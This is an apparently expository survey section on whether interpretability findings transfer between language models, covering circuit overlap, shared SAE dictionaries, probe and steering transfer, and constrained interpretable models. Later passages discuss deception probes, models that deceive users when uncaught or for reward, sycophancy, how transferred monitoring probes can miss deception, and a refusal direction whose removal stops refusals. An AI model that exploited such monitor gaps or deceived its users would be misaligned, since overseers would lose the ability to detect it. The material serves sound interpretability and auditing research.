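Circuits made of large components look much the same across unrelated tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured this similarity within each of five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, indirect-object identification and science questions. For each example, the study selected the 10% of components with the highest estimated effect on the answer. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its examples.

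When the components were attention heads and whole layers of neurons, a task's circuit typically included 89% of the components selected for a single example. But removing that circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With a second method of estimating effects, the gap was 5.4 points. When the components were individual neurons, the gaps were 27 to 29 points, but a task's circuit included only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical example.

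The method also affected which components appeared in a circuit. The study measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. Circuits that the first method found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. Comparing two models with a different method for each could therefore make a shared circuit look different, and using the same method for both could produce an overlap that has little to do with the task.

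Much of the overlap comes from layers of neurons that seem necessary for every task a model performs. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by the circuits for all six tasks were layers of this kind. If two models' circuits for addition share such layers, a researcher should first check whether the models' circuits for unrelated tasks share them too.

This mainly weakens the earlier evidence on circuit size. Tigges and colleagues measured size with the same method of estimating effects, so part of the growth they found in larger models could come from general-purpose components. But they classified the heads in the indirect-object circuit by separately testing what each head does, and a general-purpose component would be unlikely to pass a test for copying names.

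Merullo and colleagues had also treated overlap as evidence of a shared algorithm, in their case between the indirect-object task and a second task in GPT-2 medium. In the second task, the model reads a list of coloured objects and names the colour of one. Of the 32 attention heads in either circuit, 25 were in both. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* argues that circuits can share components because every task needs them. This objection is weaker here because the shared components are all attention heads, which can differ between tasks. Merullo and colleagues point out that in GPT-2 small, the circuit for completing a phrase like "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year shares essentially no heads with the indirect-object circuit.

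Merullo and colleagues also tested the overlap with an intervention. GPT-2 medium named the right colour only 49.6% of the time. The heads that steer attention away from wrong answers were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours. When the researchers adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the indirect-object task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and later heads changed as expected from the indirect-object circuit.

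## Whether an explanation of one model holds for another

Some parts of an explanation are easier to reuse than others. A method, such as training an SAE or knocking out attention heads, may carry over to a new model. A general principle, such as the two-step procedure behind induction heads, may also carry over. A labelled feature, such as a direction for Arabic script, carries over if the new model has a counterpart. The most ambitious thing to transfer is a prediction about what a particular model will do, such as that it would stop refusing harmful requests if a certain direction were removed.

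If strong universality holds, all of these should carry over between models trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, methods and principles should carry over, but any given feature may be missing from the new model. Someone who expects training to produce varied members of a Rashomon set would rely only on the method and want new evidence for everything else. Most direct tests concern labelled features and the directions that represent them, because researchers can move a direction from one model to another with a calculation.

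### Shared dictionaries and labels

Separately trained SAEs share only some of their entries, even when they are trained on the same model, so one can't simply copy labels from one dictionary to another. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained a single dictionary for four language models with about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so entry 500, for example, is a different direction in each model but can have the same label in all four.

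During training, all four encoders calculate how strongly each entry applies to the same stretch of text. The method rescales these strengths so that no model dominates, adds them up across models, and activates the entries with the highest totals in all four. Each decoder is trained to rebuild its model's activations both from that model's own strengths and from those of the others. Half of the time, the method selects entries using only one randomly chosen model's strengths, so that the dictionary also works for a single model.

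Used this way, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the activations on average, compared with 83.1% for SAEs trained for each model separately. Labels that were very clear in at least one model transferred well. Ognev and colleagues selected labels with a clarity score of at least 0.9 in one or more models, and these averaged 0.85 across all four, but only about 17% of the entries had such a label.

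The effects of the entries transferred less well. Three of the scores measured how well a label describes the text an entry responds to, and these scores correlated at about 0.9 between two models. A fourth score measured whether strengthening the entry makes the model write about the labelled concept, and it correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46, depending on how the labels were chosen. Ognev and colleagues conclude that the models share the meanings of entries but differ partly in how they use them.

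Training rewarded agreement among the four models, so some agreement was inevitable. Adding a new model to the finished dictionary is a harder test. Ognev and colleagues trained only the new model's encoder and decoder and left the existing entries and labels unchanged. When they held out each of the four models in turn and added it later, its reconstruction explained 97–98% as much variance as its own SAE did. For an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2, the figure was slightly above 100%. Good reconstruction doesn't prove that the labels still apply, because a new encoder could give the old entries new meanings. But for six entries whose meaning they had confirmed, the strengths in three added models correlated at 0.64 to 0.99 with those in the original models. These six are favourable cases, because most candidates failed the search that selected them.

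Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, proposed an approach that needs less compute because it trains no encoder for the new model. They used a labelled dictionary for Gemma 2 2B as a reference atlas. They ran 500,000 short texts through Gemma and the new model, then calculated the rotation that best lines up the two sets of activations. Applying this rotation to a labelled entry gives a direction for the same concept in the new model.

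To measure the loss, they steered an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards ten topics, such as gardening and video games. The score was

100 × (share on topic with steering − share without) / (1 − share without)

If steering raised the share of texts about gardening from 10% to 40%, the score would be 33. Directions translated from Gemma averaged 32 across five layers, while directions computed in Llama itself averaged 38 and random directions averaged 2.5. Translation preserved about 85% of the effect on average, though in one layer the translated directions scored 37, compared with 51 for Llama's own.

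The rotation works less well for describing the new model's activations in full. When Ognev and colleagues used a similar linear alignment to attach Gemma 3 to their own dictionary, the dictionary explained only 69% as much variance as a dedicated SAE, compared with 98% when they used a trained encoder and decoder. An atlas can thus be a low-compute way to find or amplify a familiar topic and still miss much of what the new model represents.

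### Probes and steering directions

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations, and a steering direction changes the model's output when added to them. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared how well the two transfer between instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They fitted linear maps between each pair of models on 12,800 neutral texts, so the maps contained no information about which texts were true or positive.

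Probes and steering directions have to be moved differently. Suppose that M converts activations of model A into activations of model B, and N converts them back. Adding d to A's activations corresponds to adding M·d to B's. A probe, however, calculates a score w·h from A's activations h. In model B, one has to replace h with N·h′, where h′ is B's activation, and

w·(N·h′) = (Nᵀw)·h′

so the probe for B is Nᵀw. If B were simply a copy of A with one axis stretched tenfold, a push of 1 along that axis in A would become a push of 10 in B, but a probe weight of 1 would become 0.1.

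Sadeghi and Becker scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5, so a probe that falls from 0.97 to 0.90 keeps 0.40/0.47, or 85%, of its above-chance performance. Across two concepts (truthfulness and sentiment) and six ordered pairs of models, transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. Transferred steering directions kept 44–93% of the effect of the target's own direction and did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 cases.

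This fits the shared-dictionary finding that models agree more on what a feature responds to than on what it does. But AUROC understates differences between good probes. On a scale that corrects for this, the probes kept 65–79% and beat steering in 9 of the 12 cases. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than the neutral ones, which may explain part of the loss in steering.

One can also move a probe between models without fitting a map. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each text by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred fixed anchor texts. This list of angles has the same length and order in every model, so a probe trained on one model runs unchanged on another. The table gives results for six models from three families, as AUROC in per cent. For each target model,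 Bakker and Louizos used whichever probe from the other five models transferred best. The last column is calculated from the first two.

| What the probe predicts | Target's own probe | Transferred probe | Above-chance performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, MMLU (exam questions) | 96.2 | 96.2 | 100% |
| Correct answer, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 89.1 | 73.1 | 59% |
| Unsafe output, BeaverTails prompts | 94.9 | 86.4 | 81% |
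| Unsafe output, Toxic-chat prompts | 87.5 | 83.6 | 90% |

The average over all their tasks was at least 85%, but that figure is badly misleading for TruthfulQA. Steering can be similarly uneven. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) describes taking directions that change the language of a reply in Gemma 2 2B and transferring them to the 9-billion-parameter version. The results clustered near complete success for some languages and near complete failure for others.

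Explanations transfer most easily between closely related models. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), a probe trained on the base version of Mistral 7B to identify true statements about cities was 95.8% accurate on the instruction-tuned version. A probe trained on the instruction-tuned version itself was 95.9% accurate. The two versions share all their pretraining, so this result is little evidence about whether a probe would transfer to a model trained from scratch.

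### Constraining the Rashomon set during training

The Rashomon view also raises an objection that better transfer methods would not resolve. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set, so any correction or steering based on it might not work on the model from another training run. They propose constraining the set during training so that every model the pipeline can return explains its outputs in the same terms. They work at Guide Labs, which has an interest in the argument because it built Steerling-8B on this principle and offers it to users.

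They fixed a library of more than 33,000 named concepts before training and labelled the training text with them. A concept module sits between the last layer of the transformer and the output. It splits the final activations into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, u is a similar sum for concepts the model learns without labels, and ε is the remainder. The score for each possible token is a dot product of h with that token's output weights, so it is exactly the sum of one contribution from each of k, u and ε. If "goal" has a score of 3, for example, the named concept for football might contribute 2, the unlabelled concepts 0.8 and the remainder 0.2.

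Extra terms in the loss train the module to detect the labelled concepts, keep the remainder small, and stop the unlabelled concepts from duplicating the labelled ones. Steerling is also trained to fill in masked tokens, so its training includes an input that means "no information here". Replacing a word with that input tests how much the word mattered.

After instruction tuning, concepts accounted for 89% of the total size of the contributions to the output scores, but this includes unlabelled concepts, which a person could not read in named terms. A language model judge rated how well the tokens each named concept promotes matched its label, giving an average of 3.8 out of 5. In smaller models trained over a thousandfold range of compute, Madsen and colleagues found that the module reduced performance only slightly and that the reduction did not grow with scale.

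The pretrained Steerling reportedly comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The instruction-tuned version averaged 33.6 on six benchmarks, compared with 27.9 for Llama 2 7B, 51.7 for OLMo 2 7B and 55.4 for Llama 3 8B. Differences in compute and data could explain much of the gap with the two stronger models. But Steerling scores too far below them to be an equally good alternative, so the comparison can't show that the constrained models belong to the same Rashomon set.

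A fixed list of concepts also doesn't determine how much each concept matters. Feng and colleagues' concept bottleneck models shared their named concepts but relied on different ones to recognise the same animal. Feng and colleagues trained them to differ, though, so Steerling's ordinary training might produce more similar models. Training Steerling from several seeds and comparing how much each concept contributes to the same outputs across the copies would test this directly. Even if the copies agreed, the layers that compute the concepts could work differently. Madsen and colleagues accept that their guarantee covers specified questions about the output and not every neuron or attention head.

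### The audit of a deployed model

An auditor could reply that it doesn't matter which other models training might have produced. This is an inference from Trott's distinction between claims about one model and claims about a population. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode. That explanation is true of the bank's model even if an equally accurate model would have ignored postcodes, though the second model's existence may be a good reason to criticise the bank's choice.

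The reply is convincing for an audit of a fixed model. But even for a single network, several circuits or algorithms can pass the same tests, so the auditor still has to check that the explanation predicts the effects of new interventions on the deployed model.

Explanations of other models are useful to an auditor mainly as hypotheses. A transferred probe that works saves the auditor from collecting labelled examples, but one that finds nothing doesn't show that the property is absent. Bakker and Louizos found that transfer can fail even when a probe trained on the target model detects the property well. An auditor who concluded that a model was honest because a transferred probe detected no deception could easily be mistaken.

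The reply also fails when the question is about more than one model. A developer who wants to know whether retraining would remove a defect is asking about the training pipeline, and so is a regulator who wants to approve a series of models based on one analysis.

### How many training runs a general claim needs

Suppose researchers examine k independent training runs and find a mechanism in every one. If a share q of all such runs lacked the mechanism, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)ᵏ. The 95% upper bound on q is the value that makes this chance 5%:

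q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Runs examined, all with the mechanism | Upper bound on the share of runs without it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A mechanism found in a single network could therefore be missing from 19 out of 20 runs. Many comparisons of language models have used five seeds, so nearly half of all runs could still differ. Trott's nine seeds per size of Pythia give an upper bound of 28% on the share of runs that differ at any one size. All 36 runs together give an upper bound of 8% on the average share across the four sizes.

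These figures are bounds on what the count alone can exclude, not estimates of how many runs differ. Someone with independent reasons to expect convergence, such as Ziyin and Chuang's proof for linear networks, could reasonably believe that far fewer runs differ. The calculation also assumes that researchers chose the mechanism before examining the runs. If they compare thousands of features across five runs and report those that recur, some will have recurred by chance.

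The runs must also be independent and of the same kind as those the claim is about. McCoy and colleagues' 100 fine-tuned BERTs all made the same mistake on passive sentences, which puts an upper bound of about 3% on the share of further fine-tuning runs that would avoid it. But all 100 started from one pretrained model, so they count as only one run for a claim about BERTs pretrained from new seeds, and the upper bound rises to 95%. Pythia runs can't support a statistical claim about Llama, however many seeds are used, because models with a different design or dataset belong to a different population.

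Because pretraining is so expensive to repeat, claims about large models must in practice be supported by tests of each model or by a theory of why training converges.

### Whether safety-relevant traits transfer less well

The traits auditors care about most may be the least likely to carry over from one model to another. Underspecification affects behaviour that the training data and held-out score do not determine, and features with a large effect on next-token prediction recur across models more often than others. Whether a model deceives its users when it could do so without being caught has little effect on its average loss on ordinary text, so one training run might produce a model that does this and another a model that doesn't. This argument is an inference from separate lines of work, not an established finding.

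The tests of probes don't support a simple version of it. Bakker and Louizos's probes for unsafe output transferred less well than those for exam answers but much better than those for TruthfulQA. *Rift* (2026) found that a deception probe trained on one model family also works on others, though the result is fragile when prompt length is controlled for. The finding by He and colleagues that a single direction controls refusal in each of five models also suggests that safety training can have similar results in different models.

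Other results fit the argument better. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares probes for several kinds of truthfulness, including one for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Probes generalised much better between sycophancy and the other kinds in base models than in chat models, which suggests that post-training moves sycophancy further from the other kinds in activation space. If so, two models with similar pretraining could differ in this respect because their developers post-trained them differently. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports an apparent difference between models that learned to deceive for a reward and models instructed to deceive, but it did not reappear in matched pairs from other model families.

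The gap between reading and changing a property was also wide for a trait related to honesty, admitting to not knowing an answer. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes for this trait between models, the probes kept 89–96% of their above-chance performance. But on answers the target model was unsure of, transferred steering directions produced only 30–79% as many extra admissions as the model's own direction.

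Most of these experiments test whether two models represent a property similarly, not whether they behave similarly. The probes for unsafe output, for instance, read the activations while the model is already writing its reply. They can transfer perfectly between a model that often writes harmful replies and one that rarely does, because both may represent harmful text the same way. Researchers therefore still have to test the second model to learn how often it writes harmful replies.
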